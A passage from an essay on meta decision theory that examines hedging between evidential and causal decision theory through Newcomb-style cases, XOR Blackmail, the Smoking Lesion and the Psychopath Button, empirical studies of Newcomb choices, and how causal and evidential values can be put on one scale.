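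Many philosophers object to externalism on the grounds that people don't know the true moral principles, can't easily find them out, and still have to decide what to do. A person who does what she believes is right seems to deserve some credit even if her belief is false, because she is at least conscientious, or responding rationally to what she believes.

Abelard Podgorski's more technical objection is that ignoring a person's moral beliefs can lead to options that are certain to be worse than an alternative. This can happen when her beliefs about morality and about the facts are connected. Suppose she thinks two moral theories are equally likely and knows an infallible oracle has written "heads" on a card if the first is true and "tails" if the second is. If the first theory is true, an act is worth −1 if the card says heads and +10 if it says tails. If the second is true, these values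 are reversed. Doing nothing is worth 0 on either theory.

An externalist ignores her uncertainty about the theories but keeps her 50% credence that the card says heads. Whichever theory is true, the act then has an expected value of 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, so she ought to do it. Yet she can work out that the act is worth −1 either way, because the card says heads only if the first theory is true and tails only if the second is. An externalist could reply that, given the true theory, she should also revise her credence about the card. But that would take into account her beliefs about how the theories and the facts are connected, which the simple form of the view doesn't do.

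### Which "ought" is it?

MDT also has a difficulty that theories of moral uncertainty can often avoid. If someone is unsure which moral theory is true, philosophers can say that she *morally* ought to do what the true theory requires, and that she *rationally* ought to do whatever makes sense given her doubts. But CDT and EDT are already theories of what people rationally ought to do. So if CDT is correct and a person has a credence of 0.1 in EDT, MDT seems to imply that she rationally ought to take both boxes and that she rationally ought to take only one.

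MacAskill and colleagues give a partial answer in a footnote. Utilitarians think people should promote total welfare, but they can disagree about whether people should go by what their acts cause or by what their acts indicate. Causal and evidential utilitarianism could therefore count as two moral theories, just as risk-neutral and risk-averse utilitarianism plausibly do. In Moral Newcomb, the chooser would then be unsure whether she morally ought to take one box or two, and "rationally ought" could describe the best response to her uncertainty. As they acknowledge, this doesn't cover every case. Someone who wants the money for herself in the original Newcomb's problem isn't choosing between moral theories.

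It may help her that "ought" already has more than one sense, as it does for the doctor. Given all the facts, she ought to take both boxes, which EDT also recommends once she knows what is in the opaque one. CDT and EDT differ on what she ought to do given her uncertainty about the contents. MDT concerns what she ought to do when she is uncertain about both the contents and which theory is correct.

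Philosophers who think "ought" has several legitimate senses can accept all of these. Those who think it has only one will want to know which of these should guide her choice, and a defender of MDT can't just answer "the rational one". MacAskill and colleagues regard it as an open question whether people ought to hedge, partly because of this problem, which they don't solve, and partly because a person can also be uncertain about MDT itself.

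### Can a decision theory be correct?

A credence in EDT is a credence that EDT is correct, so MDT requires an account of what makes a decision theory correct. Defining the correct theory as the one that best serves a person's goals is ambiguous, because it could mean either that following the theory would cause the best results or that following it would be the best evidence of good results. Choosing between these meanings is the original dispute between CDT and EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) write in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that any sensible decision theory is optimal by its own standard of optimality.

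The online essay *Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is probably no fact about which theory is best. It lists eight things that "better" might mean. In one sense, a theory is better if agents would do better were a miracle to override their programming at the moment of choice and make them follow it. CDT is best in this sense, because the miracle could make the predictor's forecast wrong, so two-boxing in Newcomb's problem would always pay more. In another sense, a theory is better if agents who actually make the choices it favors end up better off, and here EDT is best. Other senses concern which theory a programmer should build into a machine. On this view, asking which decision theory is correct is like asking which programming language is best. The question has no answer until someone specifies a purpose, and after that no philosophical dispute remains.

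Sjölander tries to compare decision theories objectively, by the expected utility a population would have if an intervention, such as education or policy, made everyone follow a given theory. Under certain assumptions, the theory that does best is Sjölander's own new one, personal decision theory, on which agents should maximise their estimate of what their own utility would be if they acted in a given way. The test is precise, and it could matter a great deal to someone designing a curriculum. But it measures the effects of imposing a theory, so an evidentialist can ask why effects are the right thing to measure. Causalists can respond to the test as they do to Nozick's pills, by distinguishing whether a theory is worth teaching from whether it is correct.

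There may be no neutral way to measure the performance of decision theories, but one of them could still be correct. Each moral theory also does best by its own standard, yet people argue about moral theories and are more confident in some than in others. A realist about decision theory can say that the correct theory is the one that identifies what people have most reason to do, and that the evidence for it consists of arguments and judgements about cases. This doesn't define correctness in simpler terms, but few people would demand such a definition before forming a view about ethics.

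MDT can also guide someone who has some doubt that any decision theory is correct. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 that no decision theory is correct, 0.45 in CDT and 0.05 in EDT. If the first possibility gives her no reason to prefer either option, it does not affect the comparison. In the standard Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is then better by 0.05 × $979,000 − 0.45 × $1,000, or $48,500. This is half the advantage it has for someone with credences of 0.9 in CDT and 0.1 in EDT, but the recommendation is the same. Her credences would fail to guide her only if she were certain that no theory is correct. She could still choose weights that suit her, but that would be closer to using Nozick's formula than MDT.

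### Can one bad verdict refute EDT?

Even if the theories can be correct or incorrect, a clear counterexample to EDT might seem to justify giving it no credence at all. The usual candidate is XOR Blackmail, which Isaacs and Levinstein trace to a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other, but not both".) A homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and works out how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

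- The house has no termites, and she will pay.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

The letter arrives and explains all this. Given that she pays, the house has no termites and she loses only $1,000. Given that she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT and functional decision theory recommend refusing, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. In *termite dilemma*, which sets the story in an apartment building, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail. The predictor does not threaten anyone or put the termites there.

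Suppose that one house in ten has termites. Homeowners who would pay are as likely to have termites as those who would refuse, but they also get a letter and lose $1,000 whenever their house is fine. Their expected loss is $100,900, compared with $100,000 for those who would refuse. Paying seems to provide evidence that the house is fine without doing anything to prevent termites.

Evidentialists can point out that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. People who find this "Why ain'cha rich?" argument persuasive in Newcomb's problem may find it persuasive here too. So for those who think paying is absurd, the case is evidence against EDT, but not proof that it is wrong.

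Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.1 in EDT, and thinks she would be 20 times as likely to find paying absurd if EDT is wrong as if it is right. Her credence should then fall to about 0.6%, which is still above the 0.1% at which MDT recommends one-boxing in the standard Newcomb's problem. For her credence to fall below 0.1%, she would have to think the reaction more than 111 times as likely if EDT is wrong.

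A rule that one bad verdict reduces credence in a theory to zero would also be hard to apply consistently. Many one-boxers think CDT gives a clearly wrong answer in Newcomb's problem, so the rule might leave them with no theory. One could restrict the rule to fair problems, those that don't penalise people just for following a particular theory. XOR Blackmail is fair because the predictor responds only to what the homeowner would do, so the restriction doesn't protect EDT.

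People who give up on evidential decision theory because of the termite case may also move that credence to functional decision theory, in which case meta decision theory's advice about Newcomb's problem stays the same.

XOR Blackmail creates a more direct problem for MDT. Paying is better by $999,000 under EDT, and refusing is better by $1,000 under CDT. If a person considers only those two theories, then under MDT she should pay as long as her credence in EDT is above 0.1%, even if she is 99% sure that paying is pointless.

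Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case that makes this worse without an exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. They then show him a red or green light in each of two rounds. The light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

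John sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he does pay, that is evidence that he also pays in the other round, so the light in front of him may be one he has already rigged, and a rigged light is no evidence about the coin. One version of the case makes the light bright in one round and dim in the other, to avoid a dispute about how to reason from experiences that might be repeated. In that version, his credence in torture falls to about 86.7% if he pays, so EDT recommends paying. But the kidnappers torture payers and non-payers equally often, so here even the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument counts against EDT. An evidentialist could add a requirement that a choice must still look best once the person has settled on it, and Isaacs and Levinstein concede that this would plausibly change the verdict. They are sceptical of such requirements,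 partly because they sometimes rule out every option.

If avoiding torture is worth $1,000,000 to John, paying is better by about $33,000 under EDT and worse by $1 under CDT. With only those two theories in the sum, MDT recommends paying unless his credence in EDT is below about 0.003%. Very few disputed philosophical theories deserve a credence that low, so someone who is sure that John should keep his dollar would more naturally count the case against MDT as well than just give EDT almost no credence. Under MDT, a theory with a tiny credence can determine the choice even where its advice seems plainly foolish.

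## Does the rule explain people's judgements in the standard cases?

MDT's advice seems foolish in XOR Blackmail and the kidnapping case, which counts against the theory, but MacAskill argues that several better-known cases support it. People tend to agree with EDT in some of these cases and with CDT in others, so neither theory fits all their judgements. He thinks this is because people are unsure which theory is correct and hedge between the two, perhaps without realising it.

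### A million lives or a stick of gum

His clearest examples are the two Newcomb problems that make up the Four-box Predictor, taken separately. In each, the predictor is never wrong and fills the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. In High-Stakes Predictor I, the transparent box holds a stick of gum and the opaque box can hold a wish that will save a million children. In High-Stakes Predictor II, the transparent box holds such a wish, and the opaque box can hold another wish and a stick of gum.

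EDT recommends one-boxing in both cases and CDT recommends two-boxing in both. MacAskill thinks people should clearly take one box in the first case and both boxes in the second, and MDT recommends the same at almost any credences. In the first two rows of the table, the gum is again worth as much as a life. The last two rows replace the gum with 10,000 lives, which does not change his judgements.

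| Case | Stakes for EDT | Stakes for CDT | Take one box if credence in EDT is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor I, gum | 999,999 lives | 1 life | 0.0001% |
| Predictor II, gum | 1 life | 1,000,000 lives | 99.9999% |
| Predictor I, 10,000 lives | 990,000 lives | 10,000 lives | 1% |
| Predictor II, 10,000 lives | 10,000 lives | 1,000,000 lives | 99% |

High-Stakes Predictor II is weaker evidence of hedging than it looks, because EDT recommends one-boxing there only if the predictor is almost infallible. With a 99% reliable predictor, one-boxing would save 990,000 lives on average under EDT, and two-boxing would save 1,010,000. A reader who doubts that the predictor is almost infallible will therefore take both boxes whichever theory she accepts. High-Stakes Predictor I doesn't have this problem.

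### The Smoking Lesion and the Psychopath Button

Philosophers more often test the theories on two other cases. In the Smoking Lesion, Susan believes that smoking is correlated with lung cancer only because a lesion tends to cause both. She would enjoy smoking whether or not she has the lesion. EDT seems to recommend abstaining because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining would not protect her. Most people who discuss the case think she should smoke, and many think the case refutes EDT.

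The philosopher Andy Egan's Psychopath Button case, published in 2007, causes trouble for CDT. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without them, but he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. He is almost certain that he isn't a psychopath, but he is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan thinks it would be irrational to press, and *Egan and Agents* describes informal polls in which philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly agreed.

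Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 1 to Paul, dying is worth −100, and leaving things as they are is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.001, but given that he presses it is 0.95. The value of pressing is then:

- Under CDT: 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100) = 0.899
- Under EDT: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−100) = −94.95

CDT recommends pressing the button and EDT recommends not pressing it. The stakes are about 106 times higher under EDT than under CDT (94.95 / 0.899), so under MDT Paul shouldn't press if his credence in EDT is above about 0.9%. If his credence in EDT is 5%, the MEV of pressing is 0.05 × (−94.95) + 0.95 × 0.899, or about −3.9.

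If people's judgements depend on the stakes, changing the stakes should reverse those judgements, and MacAskill thinks it does. In his Stakes-Adjusted Smoking Lesion, the lesion makes people smoke before they are 35 and then burst into flames on their 35th birthday, dying after hours of agony. Susan turns 35 tomorrow and has a passing whim to try a cigarette. MacAskill thinks she clearly shouldn't smoke it, though some causal decision theorists have told him she should.

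In the Stakes-Adjusted Psychopath Button, it is 1890 and Paul has only hours to live. He knows that the infant Hitler is a psychopath and that there is just one other, who may be Paul himself. He would slightly rather have his last hours than die killing Hitler. MacAskill thinks Paul should press the button, because he loses very little if EDT is correct and gains a great deal if CDT is. This case is fragile in the same way as High-Stakes Predictor II. EDT opposes pressing only if the link between pressing and being a psychopath is close to perfect. Otherwise, even given that he presses, there is some chance that Hitler dies and Paul doesn't, and this could easily outweigh his mild preference.

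### What credence in EDT would fit the verdicts?

MacAskill estimates the stakes in the original cases by asking what risks people would run if their acts actually caused the bad outcome. He imagines that Susan would still take up smoking if it had a 1% chance of moving her from the low-risk group for cancer to the high-risk group, and would become indifferent at around 10%. That gives a relative stakes ratio of about 10 to 1. For Paul, he imagines a gun with 99 empty chambers and one loaded one. He expects that Paul would refuse to point it at his own head and pull the trigger, even if that were the only way to kill all psychopaths, so Paul's ratio is over 99 to 1. MacAskill's own ratio in the standard Newcomb's problem is 99 to 1.

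People's judgements follow the order we would expect if they were hedging. They side with CDT in the Smoking Lesion, where the ratio is lowest, disagree about Newcomb's problem, and side with EDT about the button, where the ratio is highest.

MDT recommends smoking only if Susan's credence in EDT is below about 9%, and leaving the button alone only if Paul's is above about 1%. Someone who accepts both verdicts because of MDT must therefore have a credence in EDT between about 1% and 9%. MacAskill seems to fall in this range, since he says he feels drawn to one-boxing only once the opaque box might hold twenty times as much as the transparent one, which corresponds to a credence of about 5%.

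Most people's judgements probably don't fit the rule. Someone with a credence of only 0.1 in EDT should narrowly decide against smoking. Two-boxers are a bigger problem. With a ratio of 99 to 1 in Newcomb's problem, MDT recommends two-boxing only to people whose credence in EDT is below 1%. With the values given for Paul, it recommends not pressing only to people whose credence in EDT is above 0.94%. Almost nobody could be in both groups, yet many people would take both boxes and not press the button, which is why Egan's case worries causalists.

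Different values would allow a wider range of credences. If dying were worth −1,000 to Paul and his credence that he is a psychopath were one in 10,000, the ratio would be about 1,056 and the threshold 0.09%. But nobody has measured these values, and choosing them after seeing the verdicts makes it possible to fit almost any pattern. The order of the cases is better evidence for MDT than the exact figures, although many other rules that respond to stakes would produce the same order.

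Some philosophers would say that two-boxers who refuse to press are inconsistent. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever argument Newcomb's problem already provides against CDT. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also denies that the button is a counterexample, by appealing to what causalists accept in Newcomb problems. If these arguments are right, a theory of rational choice doesn't have to fit both verdicts, though a theory of people's judgements still does.

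### Do people believe the stories?

A simpler explanation is that people don't fully accept the stories as described. Someone facing High-Stakes Predictor I might suspect that taking one box causes the wish to be there. If she is certain of CDT but has a 5% credence that her choice affects the contents, she will choose exactly like someone who accepts the story completely, follows MDT and has a 5% credence in EDT. The same is true if Susan suspects that smoking causes cancer after all, or if Paul suspects that pressing the button would turn him into a psychopath.

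MacAskill replies that his judgement about High-Stakes Predictor I stays the same when the gum is replaced with 10,000 lives, so slight doubt about the story can't explain it. But a doubt of just over 1% would be enough. He also says that his explanation needs only the order of the stakes ratios in the three main cases, not the extreme examples. That doesn't help either, since doubt about the stories would produce the same order.

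He could make a better reply using the Smoking Lesion. Smoking does cause cancer, so people should doubt that story more than one about boxes. At a ratio of 10 to 1, a doubt of about 9% would be enough to make a causalist abstain. If people can put aside what they know about cigarettes and say that Susan should smoke, they can probably also accept that a choice doesn't change what is in a box.

### Does deliberation remove the conflict?

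The two theories may also disagree less than they appear once people take account of their own deliberation. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) sets out Ellery Eells's argument for this in the Smoking Lesion. The lesion can influence Susan's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she already knows how much she wants to smoke, smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion. EDT then recommends smoking as well, and the usual verdict doesn't depend on hedging. But Susan also knows about her whim in the stakes-adjusted version, so MDT would recommend smoking there too, contrary to MacAskill's judgement.

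Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that a suitable model of deliberation also makes EDT agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem. Khan finds that this approach doesn't straightforwardly reconcile the theories in unstable problems, where each option looks worse to a causalist the more inclined she is to choose it.

The Psychopath Button is unstable in this way. Schwarz points out in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* that Paul can't expect to press the button and remain confident that he isn't a psychopath. If his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.001, and 0.95 given that he presses, his credence that he will press can be at most 0.001/0.95, or about 0.1%. Someone who knows that he follows CDT, and that CDT recommends pressing, can't be that sure he won't press.

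The table shows how the causal value of pressing changes as Paul becomes more confident that he will press. For simplicity, it assumes that not pressing would make him certain he isn't a psychopath.

| Credence that he will press | Causal value of pressing | MDT recommends not pressing if credence in EDT is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.04% |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.94% |
| 0.5% | 0.52 | 0.54% |
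| 1% | 0.04 | 0.04% |
| 10% | −8.6 | Any credence |

The causal value reaches zero when his credence that he will press is about 1%. At that point CDT gives him no reason to become more or less inclined to press. Schwarz uses less extreme values, −90 for dying and +10 for killing only other people, and finds that the causal value is zero at a 10% inclination to press.

The evidential value of pressing stays at −94.95, because EDT evaluates pressing on the supposition that he presses. The MEV of pressing therefore falls as Paul comes to expect to press. If his credence in EDT is above 1.04%, MDT still recommends not pressing when he is sure that he won't, so he can settle on not pressing. If that credence is only 0.5%, he ends up undecided, with about a 0.5% credence that he will press. Under MDT, he can't settle on pressing, whatever his credence in EDT.

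Deliberation thus makes it easier for MDT to fit the common verdict, but it also makes that verdict weaker evidence for hedging. When the causal stakes are zero, even the slightest credence in EDT counts against pressing. A rule that follows CDT and uses EDT only to break ties would also count against it.

Schwarz uses the shifting causal value to answer another of Ahmed's arguments. Suppose a second button also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it costs a small fee and is no evidence that the person pressing it is a psychopath. Under CDT, pressing the second button is better than doing nothing, and pressing the first is better than pressing the second. Ahmed infers that pressing the first button must be better than doing nothing. Schwarz replies that a causalist choosing between the two buttons would expect to press the first, become confident that she is a psychopath, and assign pressing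 it a value close to −90. When she can do nothing instead, pressing the first button has a value of 0 once her credences settle. The causal values in the MEV formula can therefore depend on which other options a person has.

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) defends CDT along these lines with another of Egan's cases, the Murder Lesion. A citizen has a chance to shoot a despot, Alfred. 20% of people have a lesion that strengthens their resolve but makes their hands shake. Among people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Among the rest, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Killing Alfred is worth 10, not shooting is worth 0, and missing is worth −30 because he then takes revenge on the country.

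At first, shooting has a causal expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30), or 2. But Joyce says the citizen would be foolish to act on this value. He compares doing so to asking for another card in blackjack without looking at one you have already been dealt. Finding shooting attractive is evidence that she has the lesion. Once she takes this into account, her credence that she has it settles at 25%. Shooting and not shooting then both have a causal expected value of 0, so CDT permits either.

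We can also test MDT with these numbers. Her initial credence that she has the lesion, given that she shoots, is two thirds, so shooting has an evidential value of about −16.7. The ratio of the stakes is a little over 8 to 1, which puts the threshold at about 11%. MDT would therefore recommend shooting, before any further deliberation, to anyone in the 1% to 9% range, whereas Egan thinks she shouldn't shoot. He acknowledges that opinions about this case are divided, which is roughly what one would expect if stakes matter, since they favor EDT less here than in the Psychopath Button.

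MacAskill gives three reasons to prefer his explanation to Joyce's. Joyce's doesn't cover High-Stakes Predictor I or the Stakes-Adjusted Smoking Lesion. It also doesn't work if a device in Paul's brain kills all psychopaths as soon as he begins to intend to press the button, because he then has no time to reconsider. Most importantly, people judge that pressing would be a mistake, but Joyce's account permits it.

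Whether the device is a good objection depends partly on what a person's options are. *Intentions and instability* argues that Egan's objection to CDT fails if the options are intentions. Joyce answers the third point by arguing that the common judgement may be an error, because people are often too wary of risks that would upset the status quo. He suggests that some people become less comfortable with not shooting if Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people, so that shooting would prevent a loss.

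MacAskill acknowledges that the two explanations can also work together. CDT could leave Paul indifferent after he deliberates, and a little credence in EDT could then explain why pressing still seems wrong.

### Benchmark theory and risk aversion

A new first-order theory could fit the verdicts without hedging. In *Gandalf's solution to the Newcomb problem*, Wedgwood (2011) proposes benchmark theory, which compares options within each state, as CDT does, but weights each state by its probability given the act, as EDT does. *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* describes an option's score in a state as its value minus the average value of the available options in that state.

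If Paul is a psychopath, pressing is worth −100 and not pressing is worth 0. The average is −50, so relative to it pressing scores −50 and not pressing scores +50. If he isn't, pressing scores +0.5 and not pressing scores −0.5. When these scores are weighted by the probability of each state given the act, pressing gets 0.95 × (−50) + 0.05 × 0.5, or about −47.5, while not pressing gets about −0.5. Benchmark theory therefore recommends not pressing. It recommends smoking in the Smoking Lesion, because smoking is above average whether or not Susan has the lesion.

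Benchmark theory fits both main cases, regardless of anyone's credence in EDT. But two-boxing is also above average in every state in High-Stakes Predictor I, so the theory recommends giving up very strong evidence of a million saved lives for a stick of gum. It also recommends the cigarette in the Stakes-Adjusted Smoking Lesion. Someone who finds those two cases compelling has a reason to prefer MDT. She could also include benchmark theory in the MEV sum, although its scores are on a different scale.

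Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests a more modest change to CDT. Critics have complained that in some unstable problems CDT recommends a risky option when playing safe seems rational. Solomon shows that it does so only if causalists are neutral about risk. With the values used for Paul, a causalist would have to give a 0.1% chance of death about ten times the weight its probability warrants before refusing to press. We could test whether risk aversion explains people's judgements by offering them a button that carries the same risk for reasons unrelated to who presses it. If they would press that button but not Paul's, risk aversion isn't what stops them.

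### Does this weaken the case for EDT?

If people do hedge, their judgements are poor evidence for EDT. MacAskill points out that, at a ratio of 99 to 1, someone with only a 2% credence in EDT should take one box. The intuition that one-boxing is right in the standard problem may therefore show only that EDT deserves more than a negligible credence.

He thinks a fair test would have equal stakes for the two theories. Suppose the transparent box holds $10, and the opaque box holds $20 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise:

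| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the opaque box | $20 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $30 | $10 |

With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is better by $10 under EDT and two-boxing is better by $10 under CDT. MDT therefore recommends whatever the more credible theory recommends. MacAskill, who says he used to be a "stark-raving one-boxer", feels almost no inclination to take one box here. He also says that people side with CDT in the Smoking Lesion even though more is at stake there according to EDT. He concludes that such judgements support only a small credence in EDT.

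His argument is persuasive for people who share his reactions, but it depends on a weak reaction. He may feel little inclination to one-box because only $10 is at stake. He chose small sums so that value would be roughly proportional to money, but he could have used lives instead. The transparent box could hold a cure for a million people, and the opaque box a cure for two million or nothing. The stakes would still be equal, and a one-boxer might feel much more strongly about them.

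The Smoking Lesion is also less damaging to EDT if Eells is right that EDT recommends smoking. Even if people's judgements reveal a low credence in EDT, that doesn't show that the low credence is justified. Arguments such as "Why ain'cha rich?" might support a higher one.

### Experiments on Newcomb choices

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, ran experiments with small stakes that were close to balanced. They offered people a certain $1 in one box and either $3 or nothing in the other. They told some participants that an AI system had predicted their choice and filled the second box accordingly, and told others that its contents had been chosen at random. The AI system didn't actually predict anything. In the first study, with 200 people, 41% took one box in the AI condition and 26% in the random one. In the second, with 601 people, the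 figures were 42–45% and 15%.

With a perfect predictor, the stakes would be $2 for EDT and $1 for CDT, so MDT would recommend one-boxing to people with a credence in EDT above a third. But participants in the second study estimated the AI system's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, one-boxing has an evidential expected value of $1.86 and two-boxing $2.14. EDT favors one-boxing only above an accuracy of two thirds, so someone with average beliefs should have taken both boxes under EDT, CDT and MDT.

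Some participants may have thought the system was very accurate even though the average estimate was lower, but Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between the estimates of one-boxers and two-boxers. They suggest that people who believe a system has predicted their behavior tend to do what they think it predicted. Whether or not that explanation is right, a weighted sum of evidential and causal values doesn't describe these choices well.

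Small changes in how researchers present the problem also have large effects. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two online experiments about a game show, with the usual $1,000 and $1 million. In the first, 84 of 99 people (85%) refused the thousand, which is equivalent to one-boxing. In the second, only 31 of 92 (34%) did. Participants in the second experiment read that the predicting machine used information from before the show. They also answered comprehension questions about what would happen if the machine was wrong, whereas those in the first answered questions only about correct predictions.

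The payoffs were the same in both experiments, so stakes can't explain the difference. The paper's explanation is that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, and do so less when they have to think about the machine being wrong. This supports the view that many one-boxers don't fully accept the story. However, the evidence has serious limitations, because the two experiments recruited people from different websites and excluded more than two thirds of them, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks.

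Earlier studies summarised in the same paper found majorities for one-boxing. In 1974, 74% of the 652 Scientific American readers who wrote in about the problem chose one box, as did 17 of 19 participants in a 1979 experiment and 65% of the 40 participants in a 1992 experiment.

The second game-show experiment also asked people to imagine waking the next morning with no memory of their choice, and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A causalist should hope to learn that she refused the thousand, but 56 of the 61 people who took it preferred to learn that they had taken it. They may have two-boxed without distinguishing good news from good choices as CDT does, which makes it harder to interpret their answers as the result of credences in two theories.

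A direct test of hedging would vary only the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues say that they and some coauthors ran such a study, and that people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT. They give no sample size, payoffs or reference, and the study seems to be unpublished. Even a large effect would be ambiguous, because a causalist who slightly doubted the story would respond to the stakes in the same way. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also have to ask participants whether they thought their choice could affect what was in the box.

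## How can causal and evidential values be put on one scale?

When we say that more is at stake for EDT than for CDT, we compare the two theories' values on a single scale. MDT relies on this kind of comparison, called an intertheoretic comparison, whenever it adds an evidential expected value to a causal one. The main reason to think the comparison is possible here is that EDT and CDT seem to disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good outcomes are.

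### Why the units matter

Utilities work like temperatures. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different units and zero points, but both put days in the same order of warmth and give the same ratio between any two rises in temperature. Likewise, if a function V represents how a theory values a person's options, so does k × V + c, for any positive number k and any number c. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this an interval scale. Changing k or c never affects what a theory recommends when the theory is considered on its own.

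It can affect a weighted sum. In the earlier calculation for Newcomb's problem, with a credence of 0.1 in EDT and 0.9 in CDT, both theories' values were in dollars and one-boxing had the higher MEV by $97,000. Now multiply CDT's values by 1,000 and leave EDT's alone:

| | Value under EDT | Value under CDT, times 1,000 | MEV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the opaque box | 990,000 | 500,000,000 | 450,099,000 |
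| Take both boxes | 11,000 | 501,000,000 | 450,901,100 |

EDT still recommends one-boxing and CDT still recommends two-boxing, but two-boxing now has the higher MEV. The minimum credence in EDT that justifies one-boxing has risen from 0.1% to about 50.5%. Multiplying both theories' values by 1,000 would have made no difference, so MDT needs an exchange rate between the two units.

The rate doesn't always have to be exact. With these credences, one-boxing has the higher MEV until the multiplier for CDT reaches about 109. But when the weighted stakes are nearly equal, a small change in the rate can reverse the recommendation.

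Zero points matter less. Adding $10 million to both of CDT's values raises the MEV of each option by $9 million and leaves the gap between them the same. The reason is clear from the formula for the gap:

MEV(A) − MEV(B) = the sum, over all decision theories D, of Cr(D) × (V_D(A) − V_D(B))

Any constant added to all of a theory's values cancels when we subtract one option's total from another's. EDT and CDT therefore only have to be what *Moral Uncertainty* calls unit-comparable, which means that we can compare the size of a difference on one with the size of a difference on the other. They don't have to be level-comparable, which would also let us say whether one-boxing is worth more according to EDT than two-boxing is according to CDT. The constant cancels only if the credences are the same for every option, because otherwise it would count for more in one total than in the other.

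In ethics, it can be very hard to find an exchange rate between two theories' values. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who could push one person off a footbridge to save five others. Her credence is evenly split between a consequentialist theory, on which she should push, and a deontological theory, on which she must not. To hedge, she needs to know whether letting four extra people die is worse on the first theory than killing someone is on the second. The answer doesn't follow from either theory, and it is hard to see what else could settle it.

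There is also a general argument against all such comparisons. Within one theory, saying that the difference between A and B equals the difference between B and C means that the theory ranks B as exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. But each theory ranks gambles only by its own standard, so these rankings don't relate its unit to any other theory's. *Moral Uncertainty* calls this the arbitrary unit argument and rejects it. If it worked, it would apply to EDT and CDT too.

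### One value function, two kinds of probability

MacAskill and colleagues propose requiring EDT and CDT to use the same value function for outcomes, so that V_EDT = V_CDT. A decision theory covers how a person should act on her values and beliefs, but not how much she should care about money or other people's lives. Under this requirement, an act's evidential and causal expected values can differ only if its evidential and causal probabilities differ for some outcome.

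The student deciding whether to study for an exam shows why this is natural. Both theories use the same probabilities in her case, so on both, studying is worth 0.1 and not studying is worth −0.6. If we multiplied CDT's values by 1,000, they would become 100 and −600. The theories would still agree about her chances and about what passing and failing involve, but her choice would matter a thousand times more if CDT were correct, and nothing in CDT supports that difference.

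The idea of a shared value function is as old as the distinction between causal and evidential decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when Gibbard and Harper distinguished two kinds of expected utility in 1978, they based both on a single assessment of how desirable outcomes are.

They applied it to maximally specific outcomes, and the equation needs the same restriction. How good "She takes both boxes" is depends on what is in the opaque box. EDT and CDT use different probabilities for the contents, so they give that outcome different values. We can expect the two theories to agree only about outcomes whose descriptions settle everything the person cares about.

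A shared value function for worlds helps with an objection from within CDT. Paul Weirich argues that causalists need a special utility for an act combined with a state of the world. Someone considering a bet supposes that she makes it and asks what would result, but she supposes the state as a fact about how things are. A single utility for "she makes the bet and the state holds" can't reflect both kinds of supposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes formulas by Howard Sobel and James Joyce that calculate the values of less specific outcomes from the utilities of whole possible worlds. A causalist who uses such a formula can value an act and state in her own way and still share a value function for worlds with evidentialists.

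### Values from outside

A value function might come from outside decision theory. In Moral Newcomb, the chooser wants to save as many lives as possible. On her ethical view, ten lives are ten times as valuable as one, and she is unsure only whether to judge her choice by what it causes or by what it indicates. EDT and CDT both take their values from this ethical view, so those values are already on the same scale.

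She can be uncertain about ethics as well. Suppose she thinks saving an animal is equally likely to be half as valuable as saving a person or to have no value. If she averages the two values, she will value saving an animal a quarter as much as saving a person. This is how she values the outcome given all her doubts, so she should use a quarter in both the EDT and CDT calculations. If she used a quarter for EDT and a half for CDT, at least one of the calculations would misrepresent her values.

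People who want the money for themselves may also have values that don't depend on any decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account on which utilities are rational degrees of desire, which a person can have even if nobody could infer them from her preferences. If she wants the million 100 times as much as the thousand, both theories should use that ratio.

### Values built from preferences

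Other decision theorists define utility in terms of preferences. They rely on representation theorems, which show that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, such as transitivity, she chooses as if she were maximising expected value with some probability function and some value function. Her value function is then whatever the theorem produces. This makes it hard to compare EDT and CDT, because the theories call for different preferences, which might lead to different value functions.

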